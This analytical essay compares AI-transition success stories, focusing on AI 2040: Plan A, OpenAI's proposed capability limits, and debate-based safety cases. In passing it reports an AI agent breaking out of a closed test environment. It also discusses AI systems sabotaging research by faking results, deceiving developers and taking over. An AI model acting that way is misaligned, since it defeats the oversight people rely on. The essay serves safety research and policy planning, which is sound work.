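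Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, speaks for the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2040: Plan A. Lifland thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown, which the US lead can't provide, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. Amodei does want the US to pursue coordination with China, but Lifland points out that Amodei gives it little space and seems to think slowing down at home would be enough. Because Amodei put numbers on the delay and the lead, readers can compare them with the years Lifland thinks are necessary.

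The other proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier.

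They also want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That turns one of Hobbhahn's top research priorities into a possible rule, and makes monitoring research more valuable to anyone who takes the proposal seriously.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. So this story also lacks inspectors, although Altman and Brockman may have left that question open on purpose, to get other companies to negotiate before arguing about enforcement. Either way, the team that wants to work out how to verify an AI agreement now has a much better argument for funding.

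These statements also make some assumptions in the success stories look dated. Dai's sovereign singleton and pivotal tool both need a large lead over everyone else, which nobody has if the best companies are only a few months apart. Hobbhahn assumed that no company would stop racing, but according to Constantin, OpenAI says that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment. Clymer expected little political will to coordinate, at least early on, but Altman has since asked the UN Security Council for shared standards. An agreement still isn't guaranteed, but Clymer's first rule is to choose a joint pause whenever one is plausible, so Magma would have to reconsider that option.

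### The stories side by side

In the table, "specified" means the author says who does what, or what must be true, in enough detail for someone to check later. "Sketched" means there is an idea but an important part is missing, and "blank" means there is no real answer. The table omits the nine strategies from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy because each would need its own row.

| Story | Builders | Trust | Time | Other developers | Power | End | If a step fails |
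|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's five types (2019) | Blank | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched | Blank |
| Karnofsky's playbook (2023) | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched | Specified | Blank | Sketched | Specified |
| *The Checklist* (2024) | Specified | Specified | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched | Blank | Sketched |
| Katzke and Bullock (2024) | Sketched | Blank | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched | Specified | Sketched |
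| Hobbhahn (2025) | Specified | Specified | Sketched | Blank | Blank | Blank | Sketched |
| Clymer (2025) | Specified | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched | Specified |
| Amodei (2026) | Specified | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched |
| OpenAI (2026) | Specified | Sketched | Sketched | Blank | Sketched | Sketched | Sketched |

These entries are judgments, and another reader would probably change a few. For example, Altman and Brockman propose shared limits, but their entry for other developers is blank because a limit without checks or penalties won't stop a company that ignores it. Some of the sketches are very thin. Amodei's answer to what happens if a step fails is mainly that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody can build AI safely.

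### Where the detail runs out

No story specifies where enough time would come from. Hobbhahn allows three months, Clymer counts anything over about four months as a long pause, and Lifland wants many years. They differ partly because they disagree about how far AI can speed up safety research. That depends on whether people can tell good AI-produced research from bad, and none of the stories explains in detail how they would. Even *The Checklist*, which specifies the work on the first powerful systems, leaves the method for aligning much stronger ones to be found later with the help of AI researchers. A funder could support work on judging AI-produced research now, for example by paying for tests of whether experts can find deliberate mistakes in safety research written by AI.

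No story specifies how power would stay dispersed, either. Clymer counts a takeover by people or by AI as a catastrophe, but says little about what would stop Magma's own leaders from taking over. Bowman would hand the biggest decisions to legitimate institutions without saying which ones. Altman and Brockman say commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but they also want competitors to agree on limits. They don't explain how to keep those limits from protecting the companies already ahead.

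Unlike military planners, most of these authors are precise about the next two or three years and vaguest about the end state. Only Katzke and Bullock give a usable standard for judging whether the AI transition has succeeded. Hobbhahn's plan is detailed, but one reader still had to ask him what the accelerated safety research was supposed to achieve.

Expertise probably explains some of this pattern. Bowman says his background made the checklist lean towards technical research, and Hobbhahn, whose plan depends heavily on security, asked security experts to improve that part. The stories may also be less independent than they look. Hobbhahn had read Karnofsky's and Bowman's plans and found them insufficient, and Clymer commented on a draft of Hobbhahn's. All four may rely on AI to do the safety research because it is the best available idea, or because they had all been reading one another's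 work and talking.

A funder therefore shouldn't treat their agreement as four independent pieces of evidence, or expect a fifth AI researcher to fill the gaps they share. It could instead pay a former weapons inspector to write the missing section on who would check OpenAI's limits and what they would need to see. This might take a month, and the inspector wouldn't need to know how the story ends.

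## AI 2040: Plan A as a test of full specification

The stories compared so far leave large parts of the AI transition vague, including where the time for safety research would come from and how power would stay dispersed. On July 9, 2026, the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit best known for its 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, published a scenario that tries to explain both. *AI 2040: Plan A* is 90 pages long as a PDF, covers 2027 to 2040 in chronological order, and has supplements on its hardest parts. It is probably the closest thing to a fully specified success story for AI, so it's a good test of whether that much detail exposes gaps, fixes attention on one path, or both.

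### The steps from 2027 to 2040

The authors assume that without a change of course, AI companies would build superintelligence in about 2030. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who led the project, says the plan would spread this development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, describes the chapters, which go roughly like this:

- *2027*: AI agents work alongside people across the American economy. Congress passes a transparency law that changes little.
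- *2028*: AI is the biggest issue in the US election.
- *2029*: The president proposes a slowdown and China accepts. They declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training. Most of the world joins them in a "Consortium."
- *2030*: Research restarts under four principles: buy time, make almost all AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible.
- *2032–2034*: The economy grows by about 50% in one year. Fees on chips and robots pay for a dividend to every American adult.
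- *2035*: AI equals the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable.
- *2038–2040*: Alignment becomes a science and people begin to trust AI systems. Regulators let careful progress towards superintelligence resume, and people hand over so much that they could no longer shut it all down.

Throughout the human-level years, developers restrict their AI systems and keep checking them for signs of bad behavior.

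Some steps are very specific. In 2029, companies that have bought more than about $100 million worth of AI chips declare them first. Within a year, inspectors, who don't appear in the earlier four-step story, have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power. They can't trace about 1% of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers. Satellite images reveal half of the missing chips, and both governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

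Plan A at least partly answers all seven questions in the comparison of shorter success stories. For example, the deal provides the time, and inspections restrain less careful developers. After signing the deal, the US builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, within reach of the rival's forces, so both countries lose these data centers if the deal collapses. AI 2040 also sketches four other plans in case nobody adopts Plan A.

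### A year of work and a test for policies

Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director of the AI Futures Project, wrote the scenario. Dean led the research on verification, Halstead modeled secret AI projects, and Larsen had the final say. According to the group's *AI 2040* announcement, the scenario took most of its time for a year. The supplements cover subjects including verification, secret projects, the economy, alignment and how Plan A compares with its alternatives. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes the underlying idea of an arms control deal as old and simple. The attempt to work out how to implement it is new.

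The group wrote so much because it believes in scenario scrutiny, a method it first described in October 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story is passing up an obvious way to serve their own interests.

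A proposal to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI sounds sensible in one sentence but may fail once the author works out the details. If AI can do all office work, the author has to decide which jobs these people move to, how many of those jobs exist, and how soon robots can do them as well. The same can happen with a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. If a company isn't sure it can control its newest system and a rival is two months behind, the author may find that the law doesn't affect what the company does next.

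The group treats failure to write such a story as a serious warning, but doesn't treat success as proof. It compares the story to the blueprint in a construction bid, which a client can reasonably demand from every bidder without hiring them all. It also thinks scenario scrutiny is most useful for grand plans, and that "even a one-page scenario is better than nothing." So the group, which wrote the most detailed success story for AI, doesn't ask everyone else to meet strength (a) of the completeness requirement.

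The best example of a gap in AI 2040: Plan A comes from its own drafting. Its writers wanted the United States and China to pause before either had AI that could outdo the best programmers. Then they noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. So they added a crash program to develop it earlier in the story, and this changed which policies they wanted to pursue now.

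This supports the prediction that a concrete story exposes gaps, with two qualifications. First, some people already knew that verification was needed. A reader of the group's later research list pointed to a November 2024 paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on ways to verify AI agreements. The story mainly added a deadline, because the devices had to be ready before the deal. Second, the group found the problem at least nine months before publishing, so it didn't need the finished 90 pages to find it. An outline that put the pause and the inspections in order would probably have been enough.

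### What the authors still wanted to know

The day after the release, the AI Futures Project published *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of research topics. The list is the best evidence of what the story's detail exposed, because the same people had just finished writing the story. The table sorts some of the topics by whether a funder would probably think of them without the story, though others might sort a few differently.

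| Topic | Would a funder think of it without the story? |
|---|---|
| How to define a cap on robots | Probably not |
| Whether countries can agree that nobody can steal the models | Probably not |
| How to reward research that helps only large, legal projects | Probably not |
| How to spend about $100 trillion on defenses in the mid-2030s | Probably not |
| What counts as too much persuasion by an AI | Partly |
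| How to check data centers without exposing private data | Yes |
| How to keep an AI regulator independent of industry | Yes |
| How often international deals decay | Yes |
| How China's leaders would see the deal | Yes |

The robot cap is the clearest example of how specifying a policy in detail can expose a problem that would not come up in a general statement like "countries agree to limit growth." In the scenario, countries limit how fast their economies grow by issuing tradable permits for chips and robots. Chips are fairly easy to compare because engineers can count the calculations they do per second, but nobody has a similar unit for comparing a robot that welds car doors with one that looks after an elderly person. *AI 2040: Plan A* asks for a workable definition or another policy that doesn't need one.

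Any list of AI safety projects would include protecting models from theft, and one of the funder's ten proposals covers this. But in Plan A, training restarts in January 2030 because the whole Consortium has become confident that its protections work. The group says that the date doesn't matter much, since countries could stay paused for longer, but that the plan does depend to some extent on their agreeing eventually. Testing for such agreement would take a different project. A funder could give Chinese and American security experts the same evidence about one data center and see whether they reach the same verdict.

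Persuasion falls in between. People already worry about manipulative AI, but "AI 2040: Plan A" proposed a limit on it and then couldn't define exactly what the limit should forbid. An AI that explains the evidence on a tax reform may change someone's mind without doing anything wrong. Regulators would need a standard that separates this from manipulation, with or without a treaty.

The other discoveries are less useful than they look. The group notes that many of its topics matter only in a world like Plan A, where governments have greatly slowed AI down. The most detailed parts come late in the story and depend on everything before them, so a funder who pays for work on a robot cap in 2026 is betting that the treaty, the inspections and the boom will all happen. A funder who had written only the first two pages would have missed the robot cap, but that might have mattered very little.

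### How much less computing power buys how much time

The list includes the group's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power for AI research would make the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI improves itself faster and faster, six times slower. The 80% interval for the slowdown is 3.5 to 8 times.

Suppose the explosion would take one year at full speed, and safety researchers need five. By the best guess, a tenfold cut gives them six years, which is enough. By the low estimate, it gives them three and a half years, and the plan fails even if every country keeps its promises.

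If the slowdown were weaker than expected, governments could compensate by cutting computing power further. If the slowdown follows a power law, cutting computing power by a factor c makes the explosion cᵃ times slower. A tenfold cut that produces a sixfold slowdown means 10ᵃ = 6, so a is about 0.78. At the ends of the interval, a is about 0.54 and 0.90. A sixfold slowdown requires a cut by a factor of 6^(1/a), which is about 7 if a is 0.90 and 27 if a is 0.54. Negotiators would find it much harder to get companies to accept a 27-fold cut than a 7-fold one.

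People had thought about this relationship before, but the story made it decisive because Plan A gains time mainly by limiting computing power. The group says most of its uncertainty is about how fast AI software is improving today. A funder could pay someone to measure that now, without waiting for a presidential proposal. Unlike a definition of robots, the measurement would also help with any other plan that restricts chips.

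### A gap the authors left open

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by a reader who likes the plan's openness about AI research, identifies a gap that isn't on the group's list. The scenario describes in great detail how countries watch each other's computers and could destroy them, but it includes almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that.

The critique quotes a scene set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators accept this, but American regulators want to ban it, because they approve models by studying them before release. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The reader asks whether the plan is to settle such disputes through regular crises like the Cuban Missile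 Crisis. Governments would want to know the rules before they put their economies at each other's mercy, and rules that suit Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

One author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, thought they had chosen well, and would welcome a better design. In the meantime, the author argued, public research and the threat to data centers would still improve on the present situation, even if countries had to work out the rest as they went. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a government would sign.

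The exchange is good evidence for writing scenes. If "AI 2040: Plan A" had included only the line "the Consortium bans unsafe methods," readers could easily have imagined a committee with a voting rule. Because it describes who calls whom, a reader could see that no committee existed. The exchange is also evidence against relying on authors to find their own gaps, since six people had worked on the story for a year and still left this one off their list.

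The same reader also argues that China might not want the deal, because it may not expect to fall behind. The author conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but thought it would give the United States a stronger one. The reader also objects that inspectors would have physical access to nearly everything people do with AI, which governments could abuse. The scenario protects some computing power for private use but leaves far more unprotected, and it bans advanced models that people could run on their own machines. The author answered that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private use.

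So a detail that had alarmed readers turned out not to be essential. The group had warned in 2025 that a scenario doesn't show which details matter, and that debates can get stuck on the ones that don't. Greenblatt likewise thinks that verification and openness alone would help a lot, even if countries carried out the plan badly. Readers of the full story have to work out for themselves that these two parts matter so much.

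### Dates, the race and what the authors want

The 2025 post also calls anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario. Richard Ngo, who helped the group improve Plan A during drafting, later criticized the result for similar reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz describes Ngo's critique and some of the replies.

Ngo calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and says readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. For instance, Ngo would prefer a much slower handover to AI than the one in 2040. Mowshowitz says the authors would too, but readers couldn't learn this from the timeline. Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Readers may need such help with the dividend, which in 2032 pays American adults $45,000 each and people elsewhere an average of $1,200. The authors don't consider this fair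 and describe it in a note as a concession to political reality.

Ngo also advised removing the dates so that people would pay attention to the details instead of the year 2040. Mowshowitz thinks that nobody can tell such a story properly without dates, and that critics would have attacked their absence first. Kokotajlo gives a more substantial answer in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a late-July interview with 80,000 Hours. He says the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by 2040. That makes the date illustrative, so including it in the title is an odd choice.

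The third complaint is about the race between the United States and China, which the story takes as its starting point. Ngo expects AI to cause other kinds of disruption and thinks the race gets too much emphasis. Larsen replied that people already think and talk in terms of a race, especially in Washington, and that the authors had to acknowledge it. Starting from the race could make the story more persuasive and still be bad for research. A funder who starts there will look for ways to make the two countries trust each other, and may never ask what either would do about AI at home.

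Within about a month of finishing Plan A, the most detailed success story in the field, the group was working on a different first step. Its published research list included a "domestic-first" version of the plan, in which the United States regulates its own companies before seeking a treaty, and linked the idea to Ngo's critique. By the end of July, Kokotajlo had come to prefer that order. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. The group published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August.

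That is less fixation than the design experiments would suggest, although the authors, unlike the students in the coffee cup experiment, had plenty of critics. They may still be fixated on the broader idea that governments should hold AI back, since all four of their main alternatives to Plan A rely on it: a halt, domestic regulation, limits on chips and a single international project. But people who think an unrestrained race would probably end in disaster would have listed the same four before writing anything. Nobody has compared the authors with a similar group that didn't write a scenario, so we can't tell from the list whether writing one narrowed their thinking.

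Everyone else may be left with too little detail to anchor on. Mowshowitz expected most people never to read the plan, and to remember only that it involves slowing down, a deal with China, watching computers, threatening to destroy them, and a future that still arrives very fast. Marius Hobbhahn did read it, and first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right. Extra detail made a story seem more probable in the conjunction fallacy experiments, but here it apparently did the opposite. Perhaps each new detail makes the ending feel more natural only when the story is short, and a skeptical expert reading 90 pages starts counting the things that have to go right.

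### The odds the authors give

Hobbhahn's reaction matches the authors' own estimates. In a supplement by Lifland, five of them estimate how likely each plan is to happen, and Lifland estimates how well each would turn out if the United States tried it from early 2029. Hamamoto reports these figures:

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
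| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China's AI, use the time for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers and is confident only that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. In the July interview, the range for Plan A "or something like it" was 5–20%. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

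The story is still useful despite its low odds, but a funder has to discount any project that helps only if the plan happens. A project that adds ten percentage points to the chance of a great future under Plan A, and nothing otherwise, raises the overall chance by 0.3 to 1.5 points. A project that adds three points, but only under Plan D, raises it by 0.75 to 1.5. At the middle of each range, the Plan D project adds slightly more, 1.1 points compared with 0.9, but a funder who treated Plan A as certain would score it at zero.

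Other work could make Plan A itself more likely. Moving from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of a great future from 10% to 42%. A campaign that raised the probability of Plan A by three percentage points, and lowered that of Plan D by the same amount, would add about 1 percentage point (0.03 × 32) to that chance. That is about as much as the Plan A project adds, and the campaign doesn't require anyone to know how to cap robots.

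The authors still disagree about how dangerous their plan is, even after specifying it in this much detail. Lifland's table implies a 28% chance of AI takeover under Plan A, while Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), an earlier essay that used the same labels, gave a 7% risk of takeover under its own Plan A. These figures measure slightly different things, but the complete story did not give funders a settled estimate of the risk.

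### Who makes the politicians agree?

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* examines the biggest step, which comes in 2029. Friedman argues that a scenario meant to test a policy can't stipulate the political change the policy depends on. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still have no deal that both would accept. Plan A attracts China by sharing American research and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, which Washington would refuse. If the deal instead kept the American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back.

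Friedman adds that, in the story, the American president suddenly directs private companies as firmly as the Chinese government does, while the Chinese government becomes as easy to audit as an American company. Canada and Mongolia also accept data centers that foreign armies plan to seize or destroy. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections, and treat Plan A as a possible long-term outcome.

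AI 2040: Plan A concedes part of this. Its research list says its authors know much more about AI than about the politics of AI, and it asks for studies of how the Chinese Communist Party would see the deal and whether an easier version would keep most of the benefits. Kokotajlo's defense, which Mowshowitz quotes, is that it's still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a fair reason to make the recommendation, but the scenario is a weak test of it. Scenario scrutiny is supposed to catch people who don't follow their incentives, and the two most powerful people in this story change course in a single chapter.

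The gap also shows that AI 2040: Plan A is more detailed on subjects its authors knew well, such as chips. It gives the count of untraced chips down to half a percent, but the agreement itself depends on two governments that happen to be frightened at the same time. The earlier, shorter success stories were likewise more detailed on technical research than on governments, and writing more pages didn't remove this imbalance. A reader may mistake the precision of the chip count for confidence in the treaty.

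### Dry tinder

Friedman also reports that Plan A's own analysis puts the deal's chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. In the story, the deal has to last from 2029 to 2040. If a deal of this kind has a 3–15% chance of happening and a 52% chance of lasting long enough, the chance of both is about 2–8%.

That makes an objection by Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, more serious. Under Plan A, the world keeps building computers while rules prevent companies from using them to speed up AI research. Davidson calls this extra computing power "dry tinder." If the rules broke down, companies could quickly use all of it for the research the deal had held back.

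The group estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, the explosion would be six times slower. Ten times more might therefore make it six times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2029 would take two months. Kokotajlo accepts that the world could have ten or even a hundred times more computing power by the time a deal failed. A slowdown that collapses could therefore be worse than none, unless researchers had learned enough in the meantime.

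This is why reversibility is one of the four principles. The data centers in Mongolia and Canada, or switches that let each country disable the other's machines, are supposed to return the world to roughly where it was before the deal. The reader who asked about settling disputes doubts that the threat would be as stable as the nuclear one. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but the warning of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree. Friedman worries that a country could destroy or seize the computers during a false alarm.

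The research list extends Davidson's point by suggesting a version of Plan A that limits total computing power instead of relying on rules about research methods. This version would be easier to enforce and would leave less computing power available to fuel a rapid advance in AI. Plan A's detail exposed a problem, which is what supporters of full specification hope detail will do. Nobody could have raised Davidson's objection against "countries slow down AI," because it concerns the particular way they slow it down.

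### A roadmap for a worse world

A success story that will probably not happen needs a companion for the more likely case. One supplement, a roadmap for alignment by Greenblatt and Larsen, assumes Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes it. A responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months, and its leaders will pay a high price for safety but still tend to press ahead. The work has four phases:

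1. *Preparation* lasts until AI makes the labor of AI research about three times as productive.
2. *Mitigation* follows, when AI systems could seriously deceive their developers but can also speed up safety research a great deal.
3. *The pause* begins by default once AI is capable enough to take over safety research, if it were also trustworthy. The company spends most of its lead on making it so.
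4. *After the handoff*, AI systems manage further progress and have to deal with the remaining competitors.

The authors call the roadmap a very rough draft and say that its most likely result is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. That fits Lifland's table, which gives Plan C only a 40% chance of avoiding such a takeover. They still give advice for it, suggesting for instance that a company could pause a little before its competitors catch up, or stop completely and give its safety research to whoever overtakes it. They doubt a chief executive would choose to stop.

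Greenblatt's 2025 essay had recommended that safety efforts mainly target worlds like Plans C and D. The group nevertheless wrote 90 pages on Plan A and covered the world a funder is more likely to face in rough research notes. This is a reasonable choice for people who want to change what governments aim for, but the notes may be more useful to someone deciding which technical research to fund this year.

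Plan A also draws on the roadmap for its most important step, the handover to AI systems that ends the scenario. In the *AI 2040: Plan A* discussion on the Alignment Forum, one of the scenario's authors says that the group's fullest treatment of the handover is in the roadmap, which assumes much less time. In the same comment, the author says that making AI good enough at philosophy to solve the remaining problems may be very difficult, and wishes the group had thought about it more carefully. The most complete story available therefore still leaves its last step mostly unspecified.

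### The call for rivals

The group's research list begins with a request for other people to write competing scenarios. The group points out that nobody has publicly worked out another plan in nearly as much depth, which makes the alternatives hard to judge and may hide their contradictions. Besides its four main alternatives, the group wants variations on Plan A and plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out. It was considering cash prizes for useful follow-up work.

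Until those exist, comparisons will be lopsided. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a full halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that a longer halt gives secret projects more time to succeed. But the group puts the chance of its own deal failing within ten years at close to 50%, and Lifland's table has no estimates for a halt. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks that attempting it might convince leaders to choose a halt instead. A funder can't tell who is right by comparing a 90-page plan with a brief sketch.

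The experiments on explaining several outcomes suggest that a second story reduces bias only if people find it believable. They may not believe a weak sketch by opponents of a halt, so supporters of a halt should write the story. They wouldn't need a year, since the most useful discoveries in Plan A came from working out a few steps: when the inspectors must be ready, how much time a cut in computing power gains, and who decides when two governments disagree. They could start with the same three steps and add the conditions for ending the halt.

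## Research programmes with and without a complete success story

Few researchers wait for a full account of a successful AI transition before choosing what to work on. Some alignment groups start from a finished argument, but it covers one AI system rather than the whole transition. Others propose an idea and try to break it, or pick a problem they can measure on today's systems. The records of these groups are about the closest thing in real AI research to a test of whether a full success story must come before research priorities.

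### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. An elevator company might argue that its elevator can't fall, because the cable holds ten times the maximum load and a brake catches the car if the cable snaps, and attach test results for the cable and the brake. Google DeepMind has promised safety cases for future AI systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised similar documents.

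The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, writes unfinished safety cases to find out what research it needs. It argues, much as supporters of success stories do, that researchers who can't tell which problem is most critical drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter more overall. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains that a safety case also splits a broad claim into smaller ones that different people can work on at the same time.

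In 2024, UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* argued that safety case sketches should be detailed even where that requires guessing, because people can check a detailed sketch for holes more easily than a high-level argument. It accepted that guessed details would make a sketch less widely applicable.

### An argument for trusting an AI researcher

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own research. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. A second copy of the AI answers the developers' questions but can't run code. The safety case's top claim is that this system will not cause unacceptable outcomes. Buhl and colleagues examine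 one danger in detail, which is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

People can't reliably check the work of such a system themselves, so the company trains it through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge decides who is right, and the training rewards them accordingly. The hope is that lies are hard to defend against an equally clever opponent. The top claim then rests on four others:

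1. Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can, so neither side would do much better with a different policy.
2. An agent that debates this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the company uses the agent, because the debates and the retraining continue.
4. In this setting, a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster.

The fourth claim depends on counting bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and at most 0.1% of them are bad, so it takes at most about one bad action per run. If convincing sabotage requires ten, one run isn't enough. The argument fails if the agent can coordinate across ten runs, which is why the company resets the data center. It also fails if the agent can save up its bad actions for a single run.

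Buhl and colleagues break each claim into subclaims until they reach something that evidence could support. They also list "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. Where they have no evidence, they leave the space for it blank.

| Claim | What it depends on | What was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Good debating | The agent doesn't avoid strategies in training that would earn it high rewards | Any robust way to guarantee this |
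| 2. Few wrong answers | Judges make no serious systematic mistakes, and small errors in the debate don't flip its result | Good evidence on judges, and any evidence on small errors |
| 3. No drift | The company retrains the agent often enough | Little, as long as single mistakes do little harm |
| 4. No disaster | Sabotage takes many bad actions | A detailed argument for two of the three threats |

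The second claim is the most difficult, because nobody can compare the agent's answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues compare them with an imaginary debate that explores every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge ruling on each path. A real debate follows only one path, but it is still informative if both sides are skilled, just as a single game of Go between strong players is some evidence of who is better.

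Debate can fail if a debater makes a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time, known as an obfuscated argument. Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch for a new form of debate that should make this a losing strategy, though they weren't certain it would. The new form doesn't stop a debater from changing the meaning of a word partway through an argument, and a judge who sees only the final piece might not notice.

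The experiments on debate also had mixed results. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters knew things the judges didn't, but this hadn't yet carried over to cases where the debaters had little or no extra information.

### From blank boxes to an agenda

Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. They turn the gaps into five areas for research: better forms of debate, experiments on whether debate works in practice, ways to ensure a model explores properly in training, settings where a single mistake could be catastrophic, and whether an AI that answers honestly would also act well.

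They report that writing the sketch clarified their thinking and formed the basis of the alignment section of UK AISI's research agenda. The institute's debate sequence later included posts on three topics that appear as problems in the sketch: systematic human errors, the new form of debate, and "unexploitable search", which is meant to deal with errors that look harmless individually but add up to serious harm.

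This is good evidence that a full argument exposes gaps, but some of the work had already started. The new form of debate was about to be published when the sketch came out, and Geoffrey Irving, one of the sketch's four authors, had helped propose debate in 2018. The sketch ranked problems within an approach its authors had already chosen, and couldn't help them decide whether to work on debate at all.

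That may have affected other people's choices. UK AISI later published a broader agenda for researchers seeking funding, in which many of the alignment questions concern debate and related methods. The institute warned readers not to take extra detail as a sign of importance, since much of it reflected what its own teams and collaborators had worked on, and offered to fund work on problems outside the list. But warnings like this made no detectable difference in the anchoring experiments. Someone who needs a grant could easily pick a subproblem the institute has already described over one they would have to explain from scratch.

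*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that such sketches differ too much from safety cases in other industries. There, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers mostly write arguments to justify a system that a company has already built. An elevator company that wrote its safety case only after installing the elevator would not learn until then that it needed a second brake. UK AISI can reply that it used its sketch to plan research, and that the sketch's argument also covers the time after deployment, when the debates and the retraining continue.

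Even a finished safety case would leave out most of the AI transition. The agent could be safe while a rival company releases a dangerous one. Buhl and colleagues hope that an agent like this could help align more powerful systems, so their argument would fit into the middle of Bowman's or Hobbhahn's story rather than replace it.

### Training stories

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed another kind of complete argument in a post called *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* He argued that anyone proposing a way to train an AI system should write a training story with two parts. The training goal describes how the finished model should work on the inside and why such a model would be safe. The training rationale explains why the training process would produce that model rather than a different one that scores just as well.

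Suppose a hospital trains an AI to recognize skin cancer in photographs and wants it to rely on the shape and color of the mole. Its doctors tend to put a ruler next to the moles that worry them, so a model that just detects rulers would also get excellent scores. The hospital can easily describe its training goal, but it can't write a believable rationale until it has dealt with the rulers.

Hubinger's examples involve much more powerful systems. *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* reproduces one in which the developers expect a nudge during training to be enough to keep the model from becoming an agent with its own aims. They use tools for inspecting the model's internals mostly to check this, so that they can stop training if they were wrong. It is easy to see that the proposal needs research on these tools, because the check is worthless if they don't work.

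A training story has to be complete from the start of training to the finished model, but it doesn't cover what anyone does with the model afterwards. It would help with only those of the funder's ten proposals that involve training an AI, and not with the proposal to verify a treaty, which needs no training rationale.

A training story also takes little effort to write, which is convenient but makes it easy to fake. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories*, written in a 2022 summer program for new researchers, retells other people's proposals in this form and acknowledges its writer's "relatively shallow understanding" of them. If an outsider can fill in both parts for somebody else's idea, a completed story doesn't show that anyone knows whether the training would work.

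### Trying to break your own idea

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), works the other way round. As he explained in *My research methodology* (2021), he thinks of an algorithm for training a safe AI and then looks for a plausible story in which it fails. If the details of the story start to contradict each other, he backtracks. If he becomes fairly convinced that someone could fill in the rest of the story, he gives up on the algorithm and tries a new one, or adds an assumption.

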